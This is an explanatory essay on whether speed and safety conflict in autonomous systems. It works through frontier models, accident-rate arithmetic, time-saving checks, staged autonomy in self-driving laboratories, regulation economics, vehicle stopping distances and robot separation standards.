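# Speed and safety in autonomous operations: complementary or traded off?

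## What does it mean for speed and safety to be complementary or to trade off?

In autonomous operation, a machine chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Driverless metro trains, warehouse robots, trading programs, automated software releases and AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps) all work this way at least part of the time. Their operators want them to be both fast and safe, and engineers, economists and regulators have long disagreed about how far those goals conflict.

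Google's software researchers call the trade-off between speed and stability "a myth" in DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel (2010) holds that nobody can maximise efficiency and thoroughness at the same time. Both can be right because they make different kinds of claims, and much of the argument about speed and safety comes from treating those claims as the same kind.

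### The terms

The definition of autonomous operation above is stricter than the one in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Recital 12* page defines autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". This could include a program that drafts purchase orders for a clerk to sign. The stricter definition excludes it because the clerk approves each action and so sets the pace.

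Removing the person also changes who balances speed against care. People at work adjust that balance from minute to minute. Hollnagel argues, in a book passage transcribed by a reader, mamund (2014), that machines make such a trade-off only if their designers built it in, and that they then follow an algorithm instead of the rules of thumb a person would use. So in autonomous operation somebody has usually set the balance beforehand, perhaps for millions of actions at once.

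A safety constraint is a rule or device that forbids certain actions or states, or makes them less likely. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, gives the example of an automated train whose doors must not open unless the train has stopped in line with a platform. The doors must also open anywhere in an emergency evacuation, so the designers have to reconcile the two constraints. Governance means the arrangements for setting safety constraints, deciding who may change them, and checking that they hold. For the train doors, it would include the engineers who write the rules, the manager who must approve any change, and the inspector who tests the doors. Leveson counts company management and government regulation as controls on a system alongside its physical design, so governance is part of the engineering problem.

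"Speed" has two senses here. The first, operating speed, is how fast a system acts or completes tasks once it is in use. Hollnagel (2023), in *Human factors in control*, gives an example from air traffic control, where people still do the talking. A standard radio clearance takes 4.7 seconds to say, and the clipped version that controllers use takes 3.0. Each arrival needs about 14 transmissions, so at 50 arrivals an hour, a controller who saves one second on each transmission gains more than 11 minutes in the hour. The standard wording is a safety constraint meant to prevent misunderstandings, and the clipped wording increases operating speed by loosening that constraint.

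Rollout speed is how fast a system is developed, released or extended to new uses. A taxi company can open in ten cities a year with slow driverless cars, or stay in a single suburb with fast ones. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) raise the two kinds of speed as separate worries about advanced AI in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Operating speed is a worry because people find it hard to supervise very capable systems that work at machine scale and speed. Rollout speed is a worry because, if AI systems come to automate AI research, progress could leave developers very little calendar time to notice problems and react. An argument about one kind of speed doesn't carry over to the other. For example, a regulator who delays a launch for six months of brake tests slows the rollout, but may make it possible for the vehicle to run faster later.

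### Slack, the frontier and complements

On a chart with speed along the bottom and safety up the side, each operator is a dot. The frontier is the curve formed by the best combinations of speed and safety that operators can reach with a given technology and organisation. Slack is an operator's distance from that frontier. Schmenner and Swink (1998), in *On theory in operations management*, proposed a theory of performance frontiers for factories, partly to reconcile researchers who thought a plant's strengths build on one another with those who thought it must trade one for another. Jed Harris and Austin Henderson, in an article on the Dubberly Design Office site, draw the same kind of chart for the design of large systems. A system on its trade-off curve can do better on one dimension only by doing worse on the other, but plenty of systems sit below the curve and do badly on both.

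With the chart in mind, three claims come apart.

- *There is slack.* Operators are inside the frontier today, so they can raise speed and safety together.
- *The frontier slopes down.* An operator who has reached it can get more of one only by giving up some of the other.
- *Speed and safety are complements.* Each raises the value of having more of the other. This is the economists' sense of the word: *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on organisations, takes it from Milgrom and Roberts, for whom doing more of one thing increases the returns from doing more of the other.

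All three can hold at once in a toy example where speed and safety are each scored from 0 to 10, the value of an operation is speed × safety, and the frontier is the line speed + safety = 10.

| Speed | Safety | Sum | Value | Can both rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 12 | yes |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 20 | yes |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | no |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 24 | no |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 | no |

The operator at (3, 4) has slack and can improve both speed and safety, for instance by moving to (4, 5). At (5, 5), gaining a point of speed means losing a point of safety, which lowers value from 25 to 24. Speed and safety are still complements at every point in the table, because an extra point of speed, with safety held fixed, adds value equal to the safety score. (In calculus terms, the cross-derivative of speed × safety is 1, which is positive everywhere.) That extra point would add 5 for the operator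 at (5, 5) and 4 for the operator at (3, 4), but the operator at (5, 5) can't gain speed without giving up safety.

Complementarity doesn't determine where on the frontier an operator will settle. Suppose that customers pay more for speed, so that value is speed² × safety. Speed and safety are still complements, because more of either makes the other more valuable. But an operator with a speed of 5 and a safety of 5 gets a value of 125, and could get 144 with a speed of 6 and a safety of 4. The best point on the frontier has a speed of about 6.7 and a safety of about 3.3. This operator would deliberately give up safety even though safety makes speed more valuable. Anyone who argues that operators will protect safety out of commercial interest, because the two are complements, needs a further premise about how much the operator loses when things go wrong and how much of the loss falls on other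 people.

The two opening statements now look less opposed. DORA compares software teams and finds that some do better than others on both speed and stability, which is good evidence that the lagging teams have slack. It can't show that the leading teams face no trade-off, because a team on the frontier would also beat the lagging teams on both. Hollnagel's statement that nobody can *maximise* both is about the frontier, so slack elsewhere doesn't contradict it. *Push and Pull* (2009), AeroSafety World's review of his book, quotes him making the stronger claim that it "rarely is possible" to be efficient and thorough at once. That amounts to saying that slack is scarce, which evidence from particular industries could disprove. Hollnagel adds that we can't expect an activity to succeed without a minimum of each. This is close to the toy example, where the product makes an operation at (10,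 0) worth nothing.

Researchers can try to measure how much slack an industry has. Chen, Delmas and Lieberman (2015) describe frontier methods, which rank firms by how efficiently they turn resources into business goals relative to other firms. But if the benchmark is the best firm in the sample, the leader in a uniformly careless industry will appear to have no slack.

The frontier can also move. If a better sensor shifts the toy frontier to speed + safety = 12, the operator at (5, 5) can again improve both, for example by moving to (6, 6). The operator can also move to (8, 4), where value rises from 25 to 32 but safety falls from 5 to 4. Risk compensation means using a safety improvement to go faster or take more risk, which cancels part or all of the improvement.

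Harris and Henderson offer Wikipedia as a real example of a better curve. The site can let almost anyone edit almost any page because its software keeps every version and lets other users undo a bad edit quickly. Harris and Henderson also argue that systems tend to move to lower curves as they grow, and as money already spent on old equipment and training discourages change.

Air traffic control shows both kinds of movement. Controllers can raise the number of flights by letting aircraft fly closer together, but this is a step along the frontier because, as Leveson points out, it reduces the safety margin, the spare distance between normal operation and an accident. Hollnagel lists the 2020 goals of the European programme to modernise air traffic management as three times the capacity, a tenfold improvement in safety, half the cost and 10% less environmental impact. A step along the frontier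 can't deliver all four, so the planners were counting on slack, new technology or both. Hollnagel asks whether anyone can reach all four targets together.

### Accidents per task and accidents per hour

The chart has so far treated safety as a single number, and a great deal depends on which number. Take a machine that does 100 tasks an hour and has 10 accidents in every 1,000 tasks, or one accident an hour. Its replacement works twice as fast, with 30% fewer accidents per task: 200 tasks an hour and 7 accidents per 1,000. That makes 1.4 accidents an hour, an increase of 40%. The general rule is

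accidents per hour = tasks per hour × accidents per task,

so the change is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. To keep the hourly figure level, a machine that works twice as fast must halve its accidents per task, and one that works ten times as fast must cut them by 90%.

Whether the new machine is safer depends on how much work it does. If the operator has 1,000 parcels to move and then switches off, the old machine has 10 accidents in ten hours and the new one has 7 in five hours, so the new one is clearly better. If there are always more parcels and the operator runs the new machine all day, people who work beside it face 40% more accidents per shift than with the old one. Making work cheaper and faster often increases the amount of it, so the accident rate per task is, on its own, a poor measure of the risk to people near the machine.

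People who report safety figures tend to give failures per task or per unit of time, but not both. DORA's researchers measure throughput partly by how often a team deploys new software, which is a form of rollout speed, and instability partly by the share of deployments that need immediate repair, which is a per-task measure. If a team goes from 10 to 20 deployments a week and cuts its failure share from 10% to 7%, it improves on both measures, but its average number of failed deployments rises from 1 to 1.4 a week.

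The European air traffic goals have the same gap, because "improve safety by a factor of 10" has no unit. If traffic triples to fill the new capacity, cutting accidents per flight to a tenth would cut accidents per year only to three tenths, while cutting accidents per year to a tenth would require each flight to be thirty times as safe.

### Small failures, irreversible ones, and failures that harm nobody

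Counting accidents also treats them all as equally severe. Suppose one system has 100 accidents a year, each causing a loss of 1 unit, and another has a 1% chance each year of an accident causing a loss of 10,000. Both have an expected loss of 100 units a year. The first system's operator learns its accident rate within weeks and can adjust. The second system's operator has roughly a 90% chance of seeing no accidents in ten years, and that clean record would provide almost no information about the risk. Faster operation produces evidence about small failures sooner, but where each task carries a risk, it also makes the large failure likely to happen sooner.

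Reversibility, meaning how quickly and completely someone can undo an action's harmful effects, matters at least as much as frequency. Wikipedia can publish edits before checking them because somebody can revert the bad ones later. Shah and colleagues confine their approach to harms severe enough to damage humanity significantly, because developers cannot wait to observe such harms before deciding how to mitigate them. Trial and error is the easiest way to find and remove slack, but developers cannot use it for harms this severe. Evidence that speed and safety improve together where mistakes are small and easy to undo is therefore weak evidence about systems whose worst mistakes are permanent.

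Finally, safety differs from reliability. Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that consistently makes its product while leaking toxins into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe. Increasing reliability can even reduce safety. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure, so the damage may be worse. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson gives the example of a gun that is equally reliable when fired in an empty desert and in a crowded mall, although firing it in the mall is much less safe.

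Stability, as DORA defines it, is much closer to reliability than to safety. Under that definition, a faulty release that engineers withdraw within minutes is a failure even if it harmed nobody, and a dangerous release is a success if it does exactly what its specification requires. Leveson reports that almost all the software-related accidents she knows of came from unsafe requirements, with the software doing what its designers had asked. A team could therefore deploy twice as often and halve its failure rate, yet ship software with unsafe requirements faster.

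## How can a safety rule make an automated operation faster?

A rule that makes a machine pause, slow down or refuse a command takes time whenever it applies. It can still shorten the whole job if it prevents failures that would have taken longer to put right. This is mostly an argument about reliability, because it counts lost time rather than harm. Other arguments concern permission. A limit that everyone accepts beforehand can replace a person's decision on each case, and a good record can persuade managers, regulators and the public to let a machine do more. (Better brakes and sensors can also permit higher speeds, but that is a matter of physics.)

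### When a check saves time

*Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (Porter and van der Linde, 1995) gives two examples from factories. 3M moved batches of adhesive into storage tanks, where one bad batch could spoil everything in the tank. The company developed a faster quality test for new batches, which cut hazardous waste by 10 tons and saved more than $200,000 a year. DuPont installed better monitoring equipment on chemical processes that produce only scrap while they start up. This reduced interruptions and the restarts that followed, which cut both waste and downtime.

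Not every check pays in this way. Suppose that a task takes t minutes and fails with probability p, and that a failure nobody catches costs R minutes of repair and lost work. Without a check, the expected time per task is

t + p·R.

Now add a check that takes c minutes and catches a share d of the failures. Each failure it catches costs r minutes to correct, while the others still cost R. The expected time becomes

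t + c + p·d·r + p·(1 − d)·R.

Subtracting the second expression from the first shows that the check saves time when

c < p·d·(R − r).

The right-hand side is the average repair time that the check avoids per task. For example, a 10-minute task might fail 5% of the time, with 400 minutes lost to each uncaught failure. A 5-minute check catches 80% of failures, and each of those then takes 20 minutes to correct. The check adds 5 minutes per task but avoids an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × (400 − 20) = 15.2 minutes of repair, so the expected time falls from 30 minutes to 19.8.

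The formula leaves out false alarms. If the check also stops a share *f* of sound tasks, and each false alarm wastes *a* minutes, the average time the check adds per task rises to *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*a*. With a false-alarm rate of 10% and 20 minutes wasted per false alarm, the check adds 6.9 minutes instead of 5, which is still well under 15.2.

Even a check that saves time overall makes most tasks slower. In the example, 95 tasks in 100 would have succeeded anyway, and each now takes 15 minutes instead of 10. Someone who watches the machine sees the delay on every task and the benefit only occasionally, which may be one reason people drop checks that were saving them time.

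If the system becomes reliable enough, the same check slows the operation down. With a failure rate of 0.5%, the expected time is 12 minutes without the check and about 15.5 with it. The break-even failure rate is 5 ÷ (0.8 × 380), or about 1.6%. Checking therefore saves less time as systems improve, and a team that uses its checks to find and remove the causes of failure will eventually spend more time on them than they save.

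The check may still be worth having. At a failure rate of 0.5%, it stops four failures in every 1,000 tasks and adds about 3,500 minutes to those tasks, or about 14 hours for each failure it stops. An operator who keeps the check is giving up speed for safety. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the failures do, but R measures only lost time. It leaves out harm that nobody can repair, so the argument for checks against such harm has to rest on the harm itself.

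### Limits agreed in advance

When a person must approve each action, much of the delay is time spent waiting for approval. In Communications of the ACM's *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, the engineer Rahul Chandel describes a messaging platform that handled two million messages a second across 47 national markets. Every new algorithm required weeks of legal and compliance review, and European requirements once halted the whole operation for several weeks. Chandel proposes that people write the rules into the software beforehand, so that it can check routine cases itself and stop for a person to review difficult ones. He reports that systems of this kind have worked more reliably than manual review, but gives no measurements.

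Writing the limits takes time too. Suppose engineers and lawyers need 200 hours to agree on them, while each case-by-case approval holds up the machine for half an hour. If the automatic check takes seconds, the operation recovers the 200 hours after about 400 tasks. Writing the limits delays the rollout but makes the operation faster once it is running. An operation whose work changes so much that it needs new limits every 300 tasks would do better to keep asking a person.

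*Safe-SDL* (February 2026) develops the idea more fully for self-driving laboratories, where an AI system plans chemistry experiments and robots carry them out. It proposes giving such a laboratory an "operational design domain", a term borrowed from driverless cars. This is a set of limits on temperatures, pressures, robot positions, stocks and combinations of chemicals, each written as an inequality that software can test. Before a robot moves, the software reserves the equipment, simulates the whole planned operation and tests the result against every limit. While the robot works, another layer of control monitors its commands, letting safe ones through unchanged and making the smallest correction it can to unsafe ones. As long as the AI stays inside the limits, the only delay is the time it takes to check them.

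When the AI does reach a limit, the rule can slow the work considerably. *Safe-SDL* describes an AI planner that tried to inject all of a catalyst at once to finish a reaction quickly. The simulation predicted a temperature spike to 300°C, more than the reactor's cooling could handle, and the software blocked the command. The planner then proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which the software accepted. The rule saved time only compared with a runaway reaction or with a laboratory where a chemist reviews every plan. *Safe-SDL* doesn't measure either comparison and leaves empirical results from deployment to later versions.

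Limits also depend on the instruments that test them. *Safe-SDL* describes an automated synthesis that made an unexpected by-product with the same mass-to-charge ratio as the intended product. The mass spectrometer couldn't tell them apart, so the system continued through the later steps and produced a complex mixture. Nobody was hurt, but the later work was wasted, and the remedy was a second kind of measurement. In the formula, d was too low for this kind of failure, and R grew with each step the system took before anyone noticed.

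A reader of Chandel's article raised a more basic objection, that building rules into a system lets the governed party govern itself. Chandel answered that people would still define the rules, and that high-stakes cases would halt until a person had reviewed them. This answers part of the objection, but it still matters who can edit the rules and who tests whether the software obeys them. If the operator does both, approval may be faster only because the checks are weaker.

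### Checks scaled to risk

An operator can save more time by checking routine tasks less thoroughly than risky ones. *Safe-SDL* would use simplified models that run in less than a second for routine operations, and detailed physical simulation for new materials, extreme conditions and reactions that might run away.

The break-even formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose 90 of every 100 tasks fail 0.5% of the time and the other 10 fail 5% of the time, with the same times and costs as before.

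| Policy | Total minutes per 100 tasks | Uncaught failures per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 1,380 | 0.95 |
| Check everything | 1,591 | 0.19 |
| Check the 10 risky tasks | 1,278 | 0.55 |

An operator who checks nothing can finish sooner and let fewer failures through by switching to checking only the risky tasks. This is the fastest policy, but checking the other 90 tasks as well would cut uncaught failures by about two thirds and take 313 more minutes. The fastest policy also relies on someone knowing beforehand which tasks are risky, which is hardest for tasks that nobody has tried.

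Permit systems can impose the same requirements whatever the risk. Porter and van der Linde complain that US clean-air rules made a firm revise its permit extensively for any process change that might affect air quality, however slightly. Regulators spent time on trivial changes when they needed it for serious ones. Massachusetts, by contrast, began a programme to waive permits in some circumstances, or promise immediate ones, for companies that chose to discharge nothing. Boards that must approve every change to a company's software create the same problem as the clean-air rules.

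### Autonomy extended as a record builds up

An operator who doesn't yet know the failure rate can begin with close supervision and relax it as evidence comes in. *Safe-SDL* defines six levels of autonomy for laboratories, from full human control at level 0 to full independence at level 5, which the paper considers out of reach for now. At level 1, a person approves each step. At level 2, the AI works while a person watches continuously, and at level 3 it works alone within strict limits with a person on standby. Osprey, an existing system that *Safe-SDL* discusses, has a person approve the whole plan before any hardware moves, so a 50-step plan involves one wait for approval instead of 50.

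Under the proposal, a laboratory moves from level 2 to level 3 after enough operations ("typically hundreds") without an incident. After an incident, it drops back automatically and can advance again only when its staff have found the cause and confirmed the correction.

If each operation fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n operations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a p of roughly 3/n, so after 300 operations without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. That is below the break-even rate of 1.6% in the earlier example, so the 5-minute check can be dropped. About 180 operations without a failure would be enough to establish, with the same confidence, that the rate is below break-even.

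The number of clean runs that justifies more autonomy when failures are minor is far too small when an explosion is possible. To show that fewer than one operation in 10,000 ends in disaster, a laboratory would need about 30,000 clean runs under similar conditions, and results from familiar reactions are weak evidence about new ones. Staged autonomy therefore works best for frequent, repairable failures, while the limits and physical safeguards against rare and severe ones have to stay in place however good the record looks.

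Where the record does count, this arrangement ties speed to safety by design, because each run without an incident brings the operator closer to working faster, and each incident delays work until somebody finds the cause. The arrangement also gives the operator a reason not to report incidents. *Safe-SDL* proposes signed logs that nobody can alter afterwards, which would make incidents harder to hide, although someone still has to read the logs.

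### Permission to operate

A machine does no work while its regulator has suspended it or its customers refuse to use it. *Governance Latency by Design*, an opinion essay from the Connected Ideas Project, bases its argument for safety on this fact. It defines governance latency as the time it takes people to detect harmful behaviour, agree that it needs a response, and carry out the response. The essay argues that operators who can do this quickly will earn enough trust to expand, and that slow governance leads people to turn to moratoria and blanket bans. It recommends staged deployment and ways to roll a system back. The essay presents no data, but the mechanism it describes is plausible.

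Suppose one fleet of delivery robots works 20% faster than another, but has an accident that leads the regulator to suspend it for three months. Over the year it does 1.2 × 9/12 = 0.9 times as much work as the slower fleet. If the suspension has probability q, the faster fleet's expected output is 1.2 × (1 − q/4) times the slower fleet's. This falls below 1 only when q is greater than two thirds. A commercial operator might well accept a 50% chance of suspension, unless the accident would also lead to large damages or drive customers away.

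The argument therefore depends on people outside the company noticing harm and being able to stop the machines. It weakens further if the public doesn't distinguish between companies. When a regulator suspends a whole industry after one firm's accident, the careful firms lose three months too, so each firm has less reason to spend money on safety. A common standard can address that problem, though economists have long argued over whether such standards help or hurt firms.

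### Can regulation pay for itself?

Porter and van der Linde made the best-known case that firms can gain from environmental regulation. In *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, Ambec and colleagues (2013) write that the idea that pollution controls can spur businesses to cut waste dates to the 1800s, but they credit Porter with bringing it into mainstream debate. The evidence concerns competitiveness under environmental regulation, so it bears on speed in automated operations only by analogy. It is still useful because researchers have spent three decades testing whether a rule can leave the firms under it better off.

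Porter and van der Linde claim that properly designed environmental standards can prompt innovations that partly or more than fully offset the cost of compliance. Economists usually object that a firm would already have made any change that saved money. Porter and van der Linde reply that firms miss some savings because they have limited attention, incomplete information and managers whose interests differ from the owners'. Rules can direct attention to these savings, reduce uncertainty about whether an investment will be worthwhile, and stop rivals from gaining an advantage by not investing. Strict rules may do this better than lax ones, which a firm can satisfy by adding a filter to the end of the old process.

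The argument depends heavily on how rules are designed. Porter and van der Linde want regulators to set goals and let industry choose the method, to reward continued improvement instead of locking in one technology, and to minimize uncertainty, for example by committing to a standard for about five years. They also admit that innovation can't always cover the whole cost of complying, especially at first.

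Their evidence consists mostly of cases. The broadest comes from INFORM, a research organisation that looked at 181 measures to reduce waste at 29 chemical plants. Only one measure raised costs overall, and of the 38 with data on payback, nearly two thirds had recovered the investment within six months. But the plants had chosen these measures themselves, so poor ones may never have been tried. The plants also cited the cost of waste disposal as a motive more often than regulation. The study is good evidence that the plants had slack, but much weaker evidence that rules lead firms to use it.

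Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, answered that such savings are special cases, "minuscule relative to control costs" in the available data. They compared the $102 billion the US spent on pollution control in 1992 with estimated savings of less than $2 billion, under 2% of the cost, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* reports. They conclude that a rule's benefits to society have to justify its cost, because we can't assume it will be free. They don't conclude that the rules were bad.

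Porter and van der Linde respond to figures like these by arguing that most American rules were badly designed and so are weak evidence of what good ones could do. The argument has some merit, but it makes their claim hard to test. If people judge a rule's design by whether it saved money, no costly rule could count against the hypothesis. To test it fairly, researchers have to classify rules as flexible or rigid before looking at the results.

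Later reviews haven't settled the matter. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications of how regulation affects productivity or competitiveness. The most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more likely in studies of regions and countries than in studies of plants, firms and industries. An OECD review, which also found the evidence inconclusive, suggests how this difference could arise. Firms that can't cope with a new rule may close, and production may shift to more productive ones, so a country could gain even though few of its existing firms do. If the rule also keeps new competitors out, productivity could fall instead.

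The evidence from cost forecasts is more consistent, though weaker. Porter and van der Linde cite a study of pulp and paper mills where compliance cost $4.00 to $5.50 a ton, against an industry estimate of $16.40. The American Prospect describes a worker safety rule that limited exposure to vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic, to one part per million. The US workplace safety agency set the limit despite claims that industry couldn't meet it. Industry did meet it, for about $20 million a year, and PVC prices rose by about 6%. The rule cost far less than its opponents had predicted, but it didn't pay for itself. The same article notes that forecasts have tended to underestimate the cost of environmental cleanup.

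### When a weak rule makes things worse

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how the effect of a rule can depend on which firm it binds. In the paper's model, a generalist firm builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist firm then adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The firms agree on how to share the revenue before either invests. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.

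In the simplest version, the firms invest only in safety. The generalist brings the system to a safety level x at a cost of x², and the specialist raises it to y at a cost of (y − x)². Customers pay y for the result. The paper's example uses a floor of 0.49 on the specialist alone and a pair of floors at 0.5 and 1. The results below come from the paper's formulas, with revenue split equally and the split held fixed. They also include a strong floor on the specialist alone, added for comparison.

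| Floors | Generalist builds to | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 on the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the generalist, 1 on the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With no rule, each firm adds 0.25. The floor of 0.49 is slightly below what the firms were already delivering together, yet it makes the final product a little less safe. The generalist now knows that the law will make the specialist reach 0.49 whatever happens, so it invests nothing, saving its whole cost of 0.06 and losing only 0.005 in revenue. The specialist does all the work for almost no profit.

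Floors on both firms raise safety to 1 and leave both with higher profits. The firms could have made the same investments without a rule, but each pays the whole cost of its own work and receives only half of the revenue from it. Once the generalist has built to 0.5, the specialist earns more by adding 0.25 than by adding the 0.5 it had promised, and the generalist can foresee this. The rule works as a commitment device because it lets each firm rely on the other to do its share.

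Laufer and colleagues prove that both results hold beyond this example. Whenever both firms receive some of the revenue, some weak floor on the specialist alone lowers safety, and some pair of floors slightly above the unregulated levels benefits both firms. They also solved 49,686 versions of a larger game where firms invest in performance as well as safety. Regulation backfired where the specialist's floor was just below the safety level the firms would have chosen anyway, a level that a real regulator may not know.

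According to the abstract, well-placed standards improve both safety and performance, but the effect on performance depends on a further assumption. The larger game includes a term for how the cost of improving safety changes when a firm also improves performance. If improving both together is cheaper than improving each separately, the firms invest in both and exceed the required level of safety. As improving both together becomes more expensive, they have less reason to invest in performance. The modeller therefore assumes whether safety and performance are complements in production, and the model doesn't establish which case describes real AI systems. "Performance" in the model also isn't specifically speed.

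Other assumptions matter. Costs rise with the square of the investment, revenue rises linearly, and firms can avoid the floor only by leaving the market. The most important assumption is that customers pay for safety. If they paid nothing for it and the costs were separate, a floor would only add to firms' expenses, and firms would have no commercial reason to want one. The model also leaves out harm to third parties, who might want the rule anyway.

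The model also complicates advice from Porter and van der Linde, who recommend that regulators act as late in the production chain as practical so that firms further up have more freedom to innovate. In the model, when a weak rule binds only the specialist, the generalist uses that freedom to stop investing. A strong rule on the specialist raises safety, but the generalist takes all of the gain and leaves the specialist with nothing.

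## Where do physics and control theory force a choice?

Operators with room to improve can become both faster and safer, but some limits hold however well they run the operation. A moving machine needs room to stop, and it keeps moving while its software processes sensor data.

### Stopping distance

A vehicle that detects an obstacle keeps its speed until the brakes engage, and then slows down. If v is its speed, t its reaction time and a its deceleration, it stops within

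v·t + v²/(2a).

Doubling a vehicle's speed doubles the distance it travels before it starts braking and quadruples its braking distance. A driverless vehicle that can see 40 m ahead, reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within those 40 m from any speed up to about 19 m/s, or 69 km/h.

With this equipment, the operator can gain speed only by reducing the safety margin. At 15 m/s, the vehicle stops in 26 m, which leaves a margin of 14 m. The margin falls to 7 m at 17 m/s and to zero at 19 m/s. At 22 m/s, only 15% above the limit, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s, because it travels 11 m before the brakes engage and has only 29 m left to slow down.

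Better equipment raises the limit, but some improvements help much more than others.

| Equipment | Highest speed that allows a stop in time |
|---|---|
| 40 m of view, 0.5 s reaction, 6 m/s² braking | 19.1 m/s |
| Reaction time cut to 0.25 s | 20.5 m/s |
| Braking raised to 8 m/s² | 21.6 m/s |
| View extended to 80 m | 28.1 m/s |

With 80 m of view, the vehicle can travel at 25 m/s and keep the 14 m margin it had at 15 m/s. This moves the frontier, but a margin in metres is an incomplete measure of safety, because if the sensors miss the obstacle altogether, the vehicle hits it with nearly three times as much kinetic energy at 25 m/s as at 15 m/s.

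Sometimes no sensor can extend the view. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, gives the example of a residential street with parked cars on both sides, where a child on an electric bike might ride out at any moment. If the child could appear 5 m ahead, the vehicle in the example could go no faster than 19 km/h. At 3 m, the limit is 13 km/h. Human drivers go faster and accept some risk.

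Mobileye separates perception from driving policy. Reducing perception errors improves both a car's safety and its performance, but the safest driving policy may block traffic. The company wants regulators to define a "reasonable risk" for driving policy. Regulators would then decide how to balance safety against traffic flow, though Mobileye would also gain an official standard to cite after a crash.

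### Robots that work beside people

Robots that share a workspace with people follow a similar rule, except that the person may also be moving. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, describes a method called speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows down or stops as somebody approaches. While it is moving, the robot must stay at least a "protective separation distance" from any person:

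Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr.

*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) explains the six terms. The distances below are for an illustrative robot that reacts in 0.1 s and brakes at 5 m/s² as a person walks toward it at 1.6 m/s, the specification's default. The values for the last three terms are assumed.

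| Term | What it covers | Robot at 2 m/s | Robot at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | The person's movement while the robot reacts and stops | 0.80 m | 0.48 m |
| Sr | The robot's movement while it reacts | 0.20 m | 0.10 m |
| Ss | The robot's movement while it brakes | 0.40 m | 0.10 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Zd | Error in the person's measured position | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
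| Zr | Error in the robot's measured position | 0.01 m | 0.01 m |
| Sp | Total | 1.66 m | 0.94 m |

The person's own movement contributes most to the required separation distance, so a robot that stops sooner can work much closer to people. In *Safe physical HRI* (2019), a robot takes 0.53 s to react and stop, during which a person could walk 0.85 m. In *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a robot needs only 0.104 s, during which a person could walk 0.17 m. The total separation there is 0.236 m, before allowing for sensor error and intrusion. But this total includes only 0.05 m for braking, and a robot that brakes steadily from 5 m/s over 0.1 s would travel 0.25 m.

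Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) write in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated the specification and made its distance formulas binding. They expect robots to take longer to commission because of the standard's new measurement and validation requirements. That would slow the rollout without changing how fast the robots work afterwards.

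Under ISO/TS 15066, engineers can either fix the required separation distance for the worst case or recalculate it as the robot and the person move. Scalera, Lozer and colleagues (2024) compared these approaches in *An experimental evaluation of robot-stopping approaches for improving fluency in collaborative robotics*. In their experiment, 27 volunteers walked along set paths that repeatedly took them into a robot arm's workspace. With fixed zones, the controller always assumed the arm's longest stopping time. A simple speed-dependent method tried a list of stopping times and picked the shortest one the arm could achieve from its current motion. This cut total task time by 53.0% compared with fixed zones, while a method that calculated the best stopping time directly cut it by 60.7%.

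All three methods complied with the specification, and all allowed for a person walking straight at the robot at 1.6 m/s. The fixed zones were much larger than a slow-moving arm needed because they were sized for the arm at its hardest to stop. The volunteers interrupted the robot constantly, though, and a robot that people seldom approach would gain less. The speed-dependent rule also requires more distance whenever the arm moves fast toward someone, so the trade-off remains. In the earlier *Enhancing fluency and productivity in human-robot collaboration* (Scalera, Giusti and colleagues, 2022), the controller reverts to the worst-case stopping time if it can't finish its calculation soon enough.

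Factories usually fix the protective separation zone around a robot when they install it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) shows that a large zone lets the robot move fast, but people walking past keep entering it and stopping the robot. A small zone avoids those stops but forces the robot to move slowly, unless it can brake harder than its motors or load would normally permit. The most productive size may therefore be somewhere between the largest and the smallest.

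The best permitted zone depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows at installation. Bajrami and colleagues used a camera to record people's movements over several shifts, replayed those movements against each permitted zone, and recommended the one where the robot would lose the least time to stops and slow running. A safety engineer then reviewed the proposal, so a camera error could make the recommendation worse but couldn't disable the robot's protection.

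Productivity rose by an average of 9% across two working cells, and in one of them the safety distance fell from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. The shorter distance still met the separation requirement, so the original one also contained slack. Bajrami and colleagues call the figures indicative because they come from only two cells. They could not recruit more companies, and the two that took part were reluctant to change an approved safety design because any change requires a new risk assessment. In a survey they cite, 75% of German firms that install robots said safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots. Some of that loss may come from the difficulty of revising a cautious design after its approval.

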